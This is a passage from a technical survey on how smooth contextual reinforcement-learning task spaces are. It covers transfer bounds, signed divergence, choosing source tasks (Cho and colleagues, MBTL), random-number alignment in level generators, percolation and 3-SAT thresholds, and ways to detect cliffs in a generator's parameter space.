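In tasks with continuous positions, the Wasserstein distance has to replace the norm in Modi and colleagues' condition. A bound for these tasks must also account for how a small displacement grows over an episode.

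Asadi and colleagues prove a result about learned models of an environment that applies equally to a pair of contexts. Suppose that the change of context moves the outcome of each action by at most $\Delta$, and that one step multiplies the distance between two states by at most $K$. If the agent takes the same actions in both contexts, its states after $n$ steps differ by at most

$$\Delta\,(1 + K + K^2 + \dots + K^{n-1}).$$

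For $K = 0.9$, the displacement never exceeds $10\Delta$. After 50 steps, it can reach $50\Delta$ for $K = 1$ and about $1{,}164\Delta$ for $K = 1.1$. A small parameter change that is harmless in a stable system can therefore be disastrous in an unstable one.

An actual policy also reacts to the displacement. Sabbioni, Corda and Restelli (2023), in *Stepsize Learning for Policy Gradient Methods in Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, include this reaction in a bound on return. If the policy's action changes by at most $L_\pi$ per unit of change in the state, their bound requires $\gamma K(1+L_\pi) < 1$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $K = 1$, $L_\pi$ has to be below about 0.0101, so the policy can barely react to changes in the state. The proof assumes that every reaction increases the displacement, whereas a good controller reacts to reduce it.

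One of Sabbioni and colleagues' test environments also breaks the assumption that rewards are smooth. In their version of minigolf, sinking the ball earns 0, stopping short earns −1, and overshooting earns −100, so a slightly harder stroke can change the reward from 0 to −100. They trained a rule for choosing the size of each learning update across courses with different friction and putter lengths. On new courses, the rule still consistently led to the best returns.

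An agent can prepare for nearby contexts without visiting them if the derivatives of the transitions and rewards also change smoothly. Chapman and colleagues train on a single context and generate artificial experience for its neighbours. They shift the next state and reward in each recorded step by the derivative times the change in context. For a fixed policy, the error in the value estimates grows with the square of the distance from the training context. The method suits physical systems whose equations are known, but not maze generators, because moving a door by one tile is a discrete change with no derivative.

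### Transfer doesn't require a smooth model

Cho and colleagues describe a family of tasks with a steep change in a state that the policy never visits. Every action in the start state leads to a safe state, where the agent stays and earns 1 per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the return is therefore 99 in every context. However, no finite $L_p$ exists, so the bound gives no guarantee.

A procedural generator can easily produce milder versions of this, for example by rebuilding a room off the agent's route. A measure of transfer should ignore such changes, and the simplest way to do that is to compare returns directly.

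### Signed divergence

Training is partly random, so the same source task can produce different policies. Cho and colleagues collect the policies that a training procedure might produce for context $c$ in a set $\Pi(c)$, using several random seeds, for instance. They define the *signed divergence* from $c_1$ to $c_2$ as the largest loss that any of these policies suffers:

$$D(c_1; c_2) = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi(c_1)} \big(J(\pi, c_1) - J(\pi, c_2)\big).$$

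In the task with two actions, suppose both sets contain the policy that picks A and the policy that picks B. When we move from the context with rewards 10 and 0 to the one with rewards 5 and 8, the policy that picks A loses 5 and the other gains 8, so the divergence is 5. In the opposite direction, the policy that picks A gains 5 and the other loses 8, so the divergence is 8. If we can tolerate a loss of 6, training in the 10-and-0 context is good enough for both contexts, but training in the other is not. We couldn't tell this from a distance that is the same in both directions.

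The asymmetry is even stronger in the door grid. The policy that finds the door loses 0.42 of return when the door moves from column 1 to column 5, a divergence of 0.42, and gains the same amount when the door moves back, a divergence of −0.42.

Signed divergence describes particular policies, so it can be large between tasks that are essentially the same. Cho and colleagues give the example of moving a box from left to right and from right to left. A policy that doesn't exploit the symmetry may fail completely when the direction changes.

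A low divergence doesn't mean that a policy is good, either, because divergence measures the loss relative to the policy's own score on the source. A policy that earns nothing anywhere has a divergence of zero between all tasks, just as a random policy has no generalisation gap. However, the sum of the divergences in both directions limits how far a policy can fall short of the best one in the set. In the example with two actions, this sum is 13, but the policy that picks A falls only 3 short of the best in the 5-and-8 context.

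### How many source tasks cover the space?

Given a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the *tolerance set* of a source contains every target for which the divergence from source to target is at most $\varepsilon$. The *task-space complexity* is a *covering number*, the smallest number of sources whose tolerance sets together cover the task space.

Cho and colleagues work through a case with contexts between 0 and 1. Each source produces two policies that earn a return of 1 there. One loses return at a constant rate as the context increases and gains it as the context decreases, and the other does the opposite. If the rate is 1, the divergence equals the distance. With a tolerance of 0.1, each source covers 0.1 on either side, so covering the whole range takes five sources, at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If training produced only the policy that loses return as the context increases, a single source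 at 0.9 would cover everything, because that policy loses at most 0.1 above 0.9 and improves everywhere below it.

For a space with $d$ parameters, Cho and colleagues use *local rates*, the divergence per unit of distance within a fixed radius of a source. They use the highest rate to find a ball around the source in which every loss is guaranteed to be tolerable. The number of such balls needed to fill the space is an upper bound on the complexity, and it grows as $\varepsilon^{-d}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. Halving the tolerance roughly doubles the bound with one parameter and multiplies it by about 32 with five.

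A matching lower bound needs stronger conditions. Most importantly, a step in any direction away from a source must make at least one of its policies worse, at a rate above some fixed positive minimum. If return is differentiable at an interior source, this requires at least $d+1$ policies for that source. Without these conditions, the number of sources needed can be far below $\varepsilon^{-d}$. For example, if a policy's return on its own source is close to its lowest return on any task, that policy alone covers the entire space. This can happen because the source is the hardest task or because the policy is useless.

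Modi and colleagues had earlier used a covering argument for an agent that keeps learning. Their algorithm, Cover-Rmax, divides the context space into balls and treats all tasks in a ball as one task, pooling their experience. For episodes of $H$ steps, the radius is the smaller of $\varepsilon/(8HL_p)$ and $\varepsilon/(8L_r)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a tolerable loss in average reward per step. With 100 steps, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $L_p = 0.01$ and $L_r = 0$, the radius is 0.0125, so covering a parameter that runs from 0 to 1 takes 40 balls. If the distance between contexts is the largest difference in any one parameter, two parameters take 1,600 balls and three take 64,000.

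They also prove that smoothness alone can't prevent this growth. They place hard tasks throughout the context space, each with one hard-to-find action that is slightly better than the others, and let that advantage shrink to zero between tasks. The tasks differ so little that the family is smooth, but knowing the best action in one doesn't help find the best action in the next. For any algorithm with a guarantee like theirs, the number of poor episodes must therefore grow in proportion to the covering number.

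### Testing the bounds on two control problems

Cho and colleagues counted how many sources they needed in two task spaces with two parameters each. In the first, a controller steadies a weight attached to a spring and a damper. The context is the spring's stiffness and the damper's strength, on a 100-by-100 grid. Each source has 30 controllers, made by adding noise to the optimal one. The second is CartPole, in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. The context is the pole's length and the cart's mass, on a 20-by-20 grid, and each source has five policies trained with different seeds.

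On both grids, a greedy algorithm repeatedly picked the source that added the most uncovered contexts. The table shows how many sources it needed under different definitions of the region a source covers.

| Region credited to each source | Mass-spring-damper (10,000 contexts) | CartPole (400 contexts) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tolerance set on the grid | 4 | 31 |
| Largest ball without a failure on the grid, up to a maximum radius | 40 | 95 |
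| Ball based on the highest local rate on the grid | 113 | 178 |
| Ball based on an estimated local rate, plus a 10% margin | 139 | 229 |
| The same estimated balls, with random instead of greedy selection | 296 (median) | 290 (mean) |

Greedy selection with estimated balls needed 53% fewer sources than random selection on the mass-spring-damper and 21% fewer on CartPole. Using the exact tolerance sets reduced the number further, by a factor of 35 on the mass-spring-damper and 7 on CartPole. On CartPole, most of the estimated balls contained no grid point besides the source, so more than half of the grid points had to be sources.

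Much of the difference comes from the shape and maximum size of the balls. A ball can extend only as far as the nearest failure in any direction, even if the policy transfers well in all the others. For a CartPole source task with a 1.25-metre pole and a 1.5-kilogram cart, the tolerance set extends far beyond the ball along the cart-mass axis. The balls also depend on the units, because a difference of one metre in pole length counts as the same distance as a difference of one kilogram in cart mass. Measuring mass in grams would change every ball even though the tasks stayed the same.

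Using the local rate shrinks the balls again, because the radius is calculated as if the loss kept growing at its steepest rate. Suppose a policy's loss rises steadily to 1 over the first 0.1 units of distance and then stays there. Its highest rate is 10, so a tolerance of 2 gives a ball with a radius of only 0.2, even though the loss is within the tolerance everywhere.

Estimating the rates instead of measuring them on the grid adds only 23% and 29% to the number of sources, so better estimates couldn't close most of the gap. Return in these spaces is much smoother in some directions than in others, and a bound that depends only on distance has to treat every direction as the least smooth one.

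The condition for the lower bound fails on the mass-spring-damper. Each of the 139 selected sources has a direction in which all 30 controllers improve. The problem can therefore need as few as four sources without contradicting the theory.

Distance-based bounds can offer a guarantee for contexts between the grid points, which the exact tolerance sets don't cover. Cho and colleagues show that if the balls still cover the grid after their radii shrink by the largest distance from any context to its nearest grid point, the full-size balls cover the whole space. With this adjustment, the mass-spring-damper needs 211 sources.

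The guarantee holds only if the local rates are true upper bounds, but the rates are estimates. The estimation algorithm starts from several random distances, samples targets around the source, and moves towards distances where the loss per unit of distance is higher. It can miss a steep drop, and no finite number of trials could rule one out without further assumptions. To check the estimates, Cho and colleagues tested 20 new contexts in the ball around each selected source. All 2,780 contexts on the mass-spring-damper met the tolerance, as did 4,557 of the 4,580 on CartPole. The worst failure exceeded the tolerance by 37%.

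Estimating the rate for one mass-spring-damper source took about 46,500 evaluations on average, compared with 300,000 for testing its controllers on the whole grid. On the small CartPole grid, testing everything would have taken fewer evaluations than estimating the rate. Neither approach reduces training, because the greedy algorithm needs policies for every candidate source before it can choose among them, which meant 2,000 training runs for CartPole.

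### Choosing what to train before training it

In *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning*, Cho, Li and colleagues (2024) try to predict which source task will be most useful before training on it. Their method, MBTL, trains one policy at a time, tests it on all the target tasks, and then chooses the next source task. Each target task uses whichever trained policy scores highest on it.

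The prediction has two parts. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that fits a curve through known points and estimates its own uncertainty between them, predicts how well a policy would do on its own source $c$. It gives a mean $\mu(c)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(c)$. MBTL then assumes that the policy loses a constant amount $b$ for each unit of distance to the target $c'$. The score of a candidate source is

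$$a(c) = \mathbb{E}_{c'}\Big[\max\big(0,\; \mu(c) + \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(c) - b\,|c-c'| - J_{\text{best}}(c')\big)\Big],$$

where $J_{\text{best}}(c')$ is the highest return so far on $c'$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the method favours sources with uncertain results. In words, MBTL picks the source with the largest average improvement over the existing policies, under an optimistic forecast.

Suppose there are 11 contexts, numbered 0 to 10, and one policy, trained on context 3. Every policy scores 1 on the context it was trained on and loses 0.1 per unit of distance from it, with no uncertainty. Adding a policy trained on context 4 would improve the average by about 0.06, because it mostly repeats what the first can do. Training on context 10 instead would add about 0.15, and training on context 8 would add the most, 0.17.

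Cho and colleagues tested MBTL on 12 variations of simulated control problems, each with 100 contexts, and on 10 variations of traffic problems with 40 or 50 contexts. They compared it with training a separate policy for each context and training a single policy on all of them. MBTL matched the better of these two approaches with "up to 43x" fewer samples. This ratio is the number of contexts divided by the number of policies that MBTL needed.

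The figure of 43 comes from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, when either friction or stiffness varied. In three runs for each, MBTL needed one, three and three policies for 100 contexts, an average of 2.33. Varying gravity gave a higher ratio of 50. The lowest ratio was about 3, on a problem in which the agent advises drivers at a motorway ramp.

These HalfCheetah results don't test MBTL's prediction method, because MBTL had already matched the baselines by the end of its warm-up, when it simply trains on the contexts where existing policies do worst. Training a separate policy for each context was also a weak baseline. With varying friction, it averaged about 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, while transferring the best of 15 policies gave 0.94. Policies trained on other contexts often did better than the policy trained on the target itself.

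The comparison with random selection is more informative because it shows that most of the benefit came from having several policies to choose from, and only a little from predicting where to train them. After training 15 policies, MBTL averaged 0.900 on the control problems, compared with 0.890 for 15 randomly chosen sources and 0.809 for separate training. The traffic averages, in the same order, were 0.767, 0.759 and 0.678. In both cases, random selection achieved about nine tenths of MBTL's improvement over separate training.

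The assumption that loss grows linearly with distance often fits poorly. For many problems, the correlation between predicted and actual loss was between 0.3 and 0.5, so distance explained about 9% to 25% of the variation. The correlation was above 0.6 for fuel-saving driving at traffic lights and close to zero for HalfCheetah, the source of the 43-fold result. The assumption also implies that transfer is equally good in both directions, and the method handles only one parameter at a time.

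### Separating difficulty from distance

A policy can lose return because it transfers badly or because the target task is harder. In the door grid, the policy that finds the door earns less when the door is further away, but it already takes the shortest path, so training on the target wouldn't help.

Zhou, Cho and Wu (2026), in *Structure Detection for Contextual Reinforcement Learning*, separate these causes. They write the return of a policy trained on $x$ and tested on $y$ as

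$$J(\pi_x, y) = f(x) + g(y) + h(x,y) + C,$$

where $f$ is the quality of the policy, $g$ is how easy the target is, $h$ is the effect of the mismatch between the two tasks, and $C$ is the overall average. MBTL's linear loss is the special case with one parameter and equally difficult targets.

In a pattern called Mountain, policy quality is constant and the mismatch is a distance, so a transferred policy's return equals the return of a policy trained on the target, minus the distance between source and target. The peaks are the returns of policies on their own training tasks, and they can differ sharply between tasks. Only the loss relative to each peak has to change smoothly with distance, so a task space can be rough in difficulty and still allow smooth transfer. Choosing sources then reduces to minimizing the average distance from a target to its nearest source.

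Zhou and colleagues found roughly this pattern in CartPole with varying cart mass, in a walking robot with varying size, and in a simulation of crop management with varying rainfall. Their method tests for the pattern after each training run. If it finds the pattern, it chooses sources by distance; otherwise, it uses MBTL's Gaussian process. The method beat the best earlier one by 12.49% on a score where 0 is random selection and 1 is the best choice with full information. They report that the test favoured the Gaussian process in a set of traffic problems where difficulty varies sharply between targets.

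### Learning a context space that is smooth

If the generating parameters give a poor distance, an agent can learn a better one. In *Block Contextual MDPs for Continual Learning*, Sodhani, Meier and colleagues (2021) consider agents that see only images and don't know the context. In a *block contextual Markov decision process*, the context can change what the agent observes as well as the transitions and rewards. Their algorithm, ZeUS, turns the agent's recent experience into a list of numbers that serves as the context. It trains this representation so that the distance between two contexts matches the estimated difference in their transitions and rewards.

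Sodhani and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is Lipschitz with constant $1/(1-\gamma)$ when the distance between two tasks is the largest such difference in any state and action. The distance is defined to make this true in any task space, so two tasks with almost identical parameters are far apart if they behave differently. Finding the largest difference is impractical, so ZeUS averages over the states the agent visits, and the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the distance it learns. The agent also has to experience enough of a new task to tell which context it is in.

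The learned distances reflect the real ones to some extent. In a running task where body length varied, Sodhani and colleagues ranked pairs of tasks by learned distance and by actual difference in length. The correlation between the rankings was 0.60, compared with 0.23 when they trained ZeUS without the part that matches distances. ZeUS also did better than the other methods they tested on most tasks outside the training range. But when they varied the runner's target speed, every method, including ZeUS, did worse the further the speed was from those in training.

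## Where do generated task spaces stop being smooth, and how can this be detected?

In CartPole, changing the length of the pole changes nothing else. Level generators, however, draw random numbers, enforce constraints, discard failed attempts or run a neural network to produce a level from its parameters, and any of these steps can turn a small change in the parameters into a large change in the task. An agent's physical limits can have the same effect even if the level barely changes.

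### One extra random draw shifts the rest

A program usually takes its random numbers in order from a long sequence that the seed fixes. Suppose a generator uses the first four numbers to place four rooms and the next ones to place monsters. If a designer keeps the same seed but raises the number of rooms to five, the fifth number places a room instead of a monster. Changing one parameter by 1 therefore moves every monster to a position unrelated to its old one.

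Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, describe this fault in epidemic simulations. They imagine a vaccine that never works. The program still draws a number for each vaccinated person to check whether the vaccine protects them. This shifts all later draws, so different people infect each other and recover at different times, and the runs with and without the vaccine differ when they should match. A designer can test a level generator the same way, by adding a draw that the program ignores. If the level changes, the extra draw has shifted later ones, but an unchanged level doesn't prove that the draws will always stay aligned.

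They fix this by computing each random number from the seed and a label for its purpose, such as "monster 3, horizontal position", instead of taking the next number in a shared sequence. Adding a room then doesn't change the monsters. Separate sequences for rooms and monsters only partly help, because one extra draw for the first monster would still move all the others.

Labels don't help when a generator starts again after a level fails a test. *Increasing Generality in Machine Learning through Procedural Content Generation* (Risi and Togelius, 2019) describes the game *Dwarf Fortress* as working this way. If a slightly higher cliff makes the first attempt fail, the generator returns a later attempt, which may have nothing in common with the first.

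### Single levels and averages over seeds

Let $f(\theta, \xi)$ be a property of the level generated from parameters $\theta$ and seed $\xi$. Its average over seeds, $F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\xi[f(\theta,\xi)]$, can be smooth in $\theta$ even if $f$ jumps as $\theta$ changes for every fixed seed.

In Stump Tracks, an environment in *TeachMyAgent* (Romac, Portelas and colleagues, 2021), a two-legged walker crosses a track with obstacles called stumps. One parameter sets the stumps' mean height, and the program draws each stump's height from a normal distribution with that mean and a standard deviation of 0.1. Romac and colleagues consider stumps higher than 3 impassable for this walker.

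Suppose a walker can clear stumps up to 3 units high, and a track has one stump whose height varies with the seed around a set mean. For any one seed, raising the mean has no effect until the stump passes 3, when success turns into failure, so success on a single level has no finite Lipschitz constant. But the switch happens at a different mean height for each seed, so the average success rate declines gradually, from 98% at a mean height of 2.8 to 50% at 3.0 and 2% at 3.2. Its Lipschitz constant is the steepest rate of decline, about 4 per unit of height. With ten stumps, the walker has to clear them all, and the success rate falls from 79% at 2.8 to 18% at 2.9 and 0.1% at 3.0. The average is still smooth, but its Lipschitz constant rises to about 7.

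Anyone who keeps a particular level and edits it has to deal with the abrupt jumps in the single-level function. Picking parameters and drawing a fresh seed for every episode gives an average over levels instead.

Reusing the same random draws makes levels comparable again. Suppose a researcher compares one-stump tracks with mean heights of 2.90 and 2.91. With fresh draws, the walker succeeds on one track and fails on the other in 28% of pairs, mostly because one stump was taller by chance. With the same draw in both tracks, the outcomes differ in only 2.5% of pairs, and in those pairs the walker always fails on the track with the higher mean, because its stump is taller.

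The gain in precision follows from the variance of the average difference between $M$ pairs of outcomes $Y_0$ and $Y_1$:

$$\frac{1}{M}\big(\mathrm{Var}(Y_0)+\mathrm{Var}(Y_1)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y_0,Y_1)\big).$$

Sharing the draws, instead of making them independently, raises the covariance from zero to a positive value. For the two tracks, this cuts the variance from $0.284/M$ to $0.025/M$, which reduces the number of pairs needed by a factor of about 11. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) reports savings of more than tenfold in some of its disease models.

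Sharing draws removes noise that would hide a small effect, but it doesn't make the task space smoother. Misaligned draws don't bias the averages, so a researcher who cares only about $F$ can also get the right answer by generating more levels.

### Thresholds in the agent and in the level

The walker's body limits the height of the stumps it can cross, and an agent's jumping ability similarly limits the width of the gaps it can cross. An agent that can jump 3 metres clears a gap of 2.99 metres but falls into one of 3.01 metres, so it can reach any reward on the far side in only one of two almost identical levels. A stronger agent's return would drop at a wider gap, so return can vary smoothly over a range of gap widths for one agent but not for another.

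Other thresholds come from the layout. Suppose a generator opens each tile of a square grid independently with probability $p$, and the agent has to cross from the top edge to the bottom by moving up, down, left or right. Physicists call this *site percolation*. On an infinite grid, an endless connected region of open tiles appears only once $p$ passes a critical value. No exact formula for this value is known, but *Results for a critical threshold, the correction-to-scaling exponent and susceptibility amplitude ratio* (Ziff, 2011) summarises several decades of numerical work and gives 0.59274602, with an uncertainty of 4 in the last digit. On a very large grid, the agent can almost never cross when 58% of the tiles are open and almost always can when 61% are.

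This jump is more gradual on small grids. On a 3 by 3 grid, counting all 512 layouts gives a 38% chance of a crossing at $p = 0.5$, 58% at 0.6 and 77% at 0.7. In the standard scaling theory, the width of the transition shrinks as $L^{-3/4}$ for a grid of side $L$, so a grid ten times as wide has a transition about 5.6 times narrower. For any finite grid, the chance of a crossing is a polynomial in $p$, so its Lipschitz constant is finite, but it increases with grid size.

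The chance of a crossing is an average over seeds. In a single level, if each tile has a fixed random number between 0 and 1 and is open when that number is below $p$, raising $p$ only opens tiles, and at some point one tile completes the first path. Newman and Ziff's *Efficient Monte Carlo algorithm and high-precision results for percolation* gives an algorithm that finds the crossing probability for every $p$ in a single run, in time proportional to the number of tiles. Before training any agent, a designer could use it to find where a tile generator's crossing probability rises sharply.

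The threshold also depends on how the agent moves. In *Square lattice site percolation at increasing ranges of neighbor interactions*, Malarz and Galam found by simulation that it drops to about 0.407 if tiles also connect diagonally. On a large grid with half its tiles open, an agent can nearly always cross if it can step diagonally and almost never if it can't. These figures don't apply to generators that carve corridors or repair broken paths, because their tiles aren't independent.

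Logic puzzles have a threshold too. A random 3-SAT puzzle has $n$ yes-or-no variables and a list of clauses. Each clause names a value for each of three variables, and at least one of those variables must take its named value. The generating parameter is the number of clauses per variable. As it increases, large puzzles go from almost always having a solution to almost never having one.

The usual figure for the critical ratio, or threshold, in 3-SAT is 4.267. Gamarnik (2026) reports in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* that Gaia Carenini proved this year that a fixed threshold exists for every clause length, and that a model at OpenAI found another proof shortly afterwards. Achlioptas and Vorobyev (2026) then proved in *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction* that the threshold for 3-SAT is at most 4.26678429403, which matches a prediction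 from statistical physics. Mathematicians have proved that the threshold equals the predicted value for very long clauses only, so its exact location for 3-SAT is still a prediction.

Gamarnik's account also shows how one clause can make a puzzle unsolvable. A variable is *frozen* if it has the same value in every solution. A new clause removes every solution only if all three of its variables are frozen at values that violate it. If $f$ of the $n$ variables are frozen, a random clause does this with probability $(f/2n)^3$, which is 2.7% when 60 of 100 variables are frozen. If a generator adds clauses one at a time, every seed has one clause that makes the puzzle unsolvable.

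This threshold is also gradual at finite size, because the clause that makes a puzzle unsolvable comes earlier for some seeds than for others. Gamarnik's bound on the variance implies that, for 3-SAT, the ratio at which this happens has a standard deviation of at most order $n^{-1/6}$. *A review of the Statistical Mechanics approach to Random Optimization Problems* (2008) explains why the transition can't be narrower than order $n^{-1/2}$. Some clauses contain a variable that appears nowhere else, so they can always be satisfied. The number of these clauses varies randomly from puzzle to puzzle, so the ratio at which the remaining clauses become too many to satisfy varies too.

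Experiments on small puzzles can give the wrong threshold for large ones and the wrong rate at which the transition narrows. *What makes a phase transition?* (2010) recounts that Kirkpatrick and Selman's 1994 experiments put the threshold at 4.15, give or take 0.05, and found that the transition narrowed as $n^{-2/3}$. The predicted threshold lies outside that range, and the transition can't narrow that fast. The same paper notes that many algorithms take longest near the threshold, so steadily increasing the ratio doesn't make puzzles steadily harder to settle.

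### Constraints that spread

A constraint-based generator fills in a level according to rules that every part must obey, so a change in one place can force changes far away. An extreme example is a rule that neighbouring tiles must alternate between black and white. Changing one tile on a 10 by 10 board then forces the other 99 to change, so two requests that differ by one tile produce levels that differ by 100.

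Most rules leave more slack, but it can run out. *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* (2026) describes how, in random puzzles with long clauses, the solutions break up into well-separated clusters at clause densities far below the one at which solutions disappear. Frozen variables then link distant parts of the puzzle. If an added clause rules out every solution in one cluster but leaves the puzzle solvable, the nearest remaining solution may differ from the old one in a large share of its variables.

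Wave Function Collapse, the algorithm that fills XLand's terrain grid, can amplify changes in another way. Many versions learn from a small example picture which tiles can sit side by side. *Evolutionary Wave Function Collapse* (2026) evolves these pictures instead of levels, which makes the search space compact. However, editing one tile of the example can allow or forbid a pairing everywhere in a much larger level. XLand's generator limits such changes by favouring the previous world's tiles.

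### Parkour's ground and ceiling

Parkour, the other environment in *TeachMyAgent*, generates its terrain with a neural network. The network takes a horizontal position $x$ and three generating parameters, and outputs the heights of the ground and ceiling at $x$. Romac and colleagues gave the network four layers of 64 units, set its weights randomly once, and never trained it. The program then shifts the ground and ceiling to meet a flat starting area and smooths them. Three further parameters set the water level and the height and spacing of "creepers", objects that climbing agents can grab.

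The network is a fixed combination of smooth functions, so the height of the terrain at any point is Lipschitz in the three parameters over any bounded range. Consistent with this, nearby parameters give similar curves in the sample terrains that Romac and colleagues show. But other samples, taken at different values of one parameter, differ greatly in difficulty.

Under the same distance between parameters, Parkour is smooth in terrain height but rugged in whether a track is passable, because an agent needs room to pass. The smallest clearance between ground and ceiling also varies smoothly with the parameters. Suppose it shrinks from 0.4 to 0.3 to 0.2 across three tracks with equally spaced parameters, and the agent is 0.25 tall. The first two tracks are passable and the third is blocked. If the ground and ceiling meet or cross, no agent of any size can get through. Romac and colleagues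 illustrate these abrupt changes with pictures of terrain but don't measure how often they occur between neighbouring tracks.

Water adds a threshold that depends on the agent's body. A walker loses control of its motors after more than 600 consecutive steps under water, and a fish does after more than 600 steps out of it. Raising the water a little can therefore make a track impossible for a walker and possible for a fish.

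### Locality

The property that Parkour's network does have is called *locality* in evolutionary computation. The *genotype* is the stored description that a search algorithm edits, and the *phenotype* is what the description produces, such as a finished level. An encoding has high locality if small changes to the genotype make only small changes to the phenotype. Without high locality, the algorithm learns little from one edit about what the next will do. Risi and Togelius say that search-based content generation depends on a good representation, partly because the representation determines which algorithms a designer can use.

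Suppose a generator stores the column of a door, from 0 to 15, as four binary digits. Columns 7 and 8 are neighbours, but their codes, 0111 and 1000, differ in every digit. A Gray code fixes this by giving neighbouring columns codes that differ in only one digit, such as 0100 for column 7 and 1100 for column 8. However, a search that flips one digit can still move the door across the room, because changing the first digit of 0000 (column 0) gives 1000 (column 15). Storing the column as a whole number and changing it by 1 avoids both problems.

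High locality doesn't guarantee smooth difficulty. A generator that stores every tile separately has perfect locality, but a single edit can fill in the only door, as in the door grid.

### Testing a generator for cliffs

The most direct test is to choose *anchor* tasks, change each one by small amounts, and measure how much a chosen property changes. XLand's mutation test did this for path lengths. For other generators, the property could be whether the goal is reachable, how many steps a solver needs, or the return of one fixed policy. The anchors should include tasks near suspected limits, such as the widest gap the agent can jump. The random draws should stay the same between each anchor and its variants.

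It helps to plot the change divided by the distance. For a Lipschitz property, this ratio stays below a constant however small the steps become. At a jump of height $J$, the ratio is $J$ divided by the step size, so it doubles whenever the step halves. Cho and colleagues estimate local rates by looking for the highest such ratio around each source task.

A *variogram*, which comes from geostatistics, summarises many pairs at once. For tasks $x$ and $x'$ at a distance $h$, it is half the average squared difference in the property:

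$$\gamma(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-f(x'))^2\big].$$

The behaviour of $\gamma$ at short distances helps identify the kind of roughness. The table gives $\gamma$ for the one-stump track, comparing a mean height of 2.90 with slightly higher ones. Success counts as 1 and failure as 0.

| Change in mean height | Single levels, fresh draws | Single levels, same draws | Average over all draws |
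|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.152 | 0.027 | 0.00142 |
| 0.01 | 0.142 | 0.013 | 0.00032 |
| 0.005 | 0.138 | 0.006 | 0.00008 |

The same generator looks like pure noise, a set of cliffs or a gentle slope, depending on how the researcher handles the seeds. With fresh draws, halving the distance between a pair hardly changes the variogram, which levels off at about 0.133, the variation between seeds at the same mean height. With the same draws, halving the distance roughly halves the variogram, because a pair half as far apart is half as likely to straddle a cliff. For the average over seeds, halving the distance divides the variogram by about four, as it would for any property with a steady slope.

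Researchers who study evolutionary search often use a random walk instead. They start from one task, make a random small edit at each step, and record the property along the way. The *autocorrelation* $\rho(s)$ is the correlation between values $s$ steps apart. If it decays exponentially, the *correlation length* is

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{\ln \rho(1)},$$

the number of steps after which the correlation has fallen to about 0.37. A correlation of 0.9 between successive values gives a length of 9.5 steps, and a correlation of 0.3 gives 0.8. Smaller edits give longer correlation lengths in the same space, so the figure means little unless the researcher also states the size of an edit.

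Correlation length describes the typical neighbourhood and can miss a rare, abrupt change in score. Suppose a parameter has 100 settings, and a policy scores 1 on the first 50 and 0 on the rest. All but one of the 99 neighbouring pairs have equal scores, so the correlation between neighbours is 0.98 and the correlation length is about 49 settings. By this measure the space is very smooth, but the score falls from 1 to 0 between settings 50 and 51. Plotting the largest changes between neighbours as well as the average would reveal this drop.

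### Telling ruggedness from noise

A measured success rate is itself uncertain, and this can make a smooth space look rugged. Suppose true success rates average 0.5 across levels with a variance of 0.04, and the correlation between successive steps of a walk is 0.9. If a researcher estimates each rate from 10 episodes, chance adds an average variance of $(0.25-0.04)/10 = 0.021$. The measured correlation drops to

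$$0.9 \times \frac{0.04}{0.04+0.021} \approx 0.59,$$

and the apparent correlation length falls from 9.5 steps to 1.9. With 100 episodes per level it would be 6.4, and with 1,000 it would be 9.0. The space is the same in every case.

The researcher can measure the noise directly by testing the same level twice with separate episodes. Half the average squared difference between the two results is the variance due to chance. Subtracting this variance from the variogram at every distance leaves the variation that comes from the levels themselves.

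More test episodes don't reduce the variation between training runs. If the researcher trains a new policy at each setting, a lucky run can make a task look easy. In Romac and colleagues' experiments on the original Stump Tracks, the share of test tasks that agents mastered had standard deviations of 5 to 26 percentage points across 32 repetitions of the same method. If the standard deviation between runs is 10 points, two settings of equal difficulty will typically differ by about 14 points when each has only one trained policy. Training five policies at each setting reduces this to about 6 points.

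Testing every level with the same policy removes this source of noise, but any cliffs found may be specific to that policy, as the "always down" policy's cliff was in the door grid. Repeating the test with several policies shows which cliffs they share. An exact solver can then show whether a shared cliff comes from the level itself.

### What a new encoding can repair

Romac and colleagues built a rugged version of Stump Tracks by cutting the parameter space into equal regions and shuffling them. If eight settings had difficulties 1 to 8 in order, cutting them into pairs and shuffling the pairs might give 5, 6, 1, 2, 7, 8, 3, 4. Some neighbours now differ in difficulty by 5 instead of 1, although the set of tasks is the same. Putting the regions back in order restores the original smoothness. Other encodings can be repaired in a similar way, by replacing binary digits with whole numbers,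 rescaling a parameter measured in poor units, or labelling random draws so that they stay aligned.

Changing the parameter can also stretch out a steep part of the space. In Stump Tracks, a designer could replace mean height with the average success rate of a chosen walker. Equal steps of the new parameter would then change that walker's success rate by equal amounts, so many settings would be close to a height of 3 and few would be elsewhere. The designer would have to measure the success rates first, and a stronger walker would need a different scale.

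If a parameter varies continuously and only some of its values produce solvable levels, solvability must switch somewhere, and no continuous re-encoding of the parameter can remove that switch. The designer can remove the unsolvable levels or change the game so that they become solvable, but either changes the task space itself. Defining the distance so that solvable and unsolvable levels are always far apart would make solvability Lipschitz, but two levels that differ by one tile could then count as distant.

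Sorting levels by difficulty has a similar drawback. Difficulty then changes gradually, but a maze and a jumping puzzle with the same success rate could end up side by side, and practice on one might be useless for the other. In Parkour, the order would also have to differ between bodies, because a rising water level makes tracks harder for the walker and easier for the fish.

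## Does a curriculum over generating parameters need a smooth task space?

A curriculum usually starts with easy tasks and moves on to harder ones as the agent improves. The algorithm that chooses the tasks is called the *teacher*. It can't test the agent on every task, so it uses results from some tasks to estimate what the agent could learn from others with similar parameters. A rugged task space makes these estimates less reliable, but how much that matters depends on how the teacher searches for tasks.

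### How four teachers use neighbouring tasks

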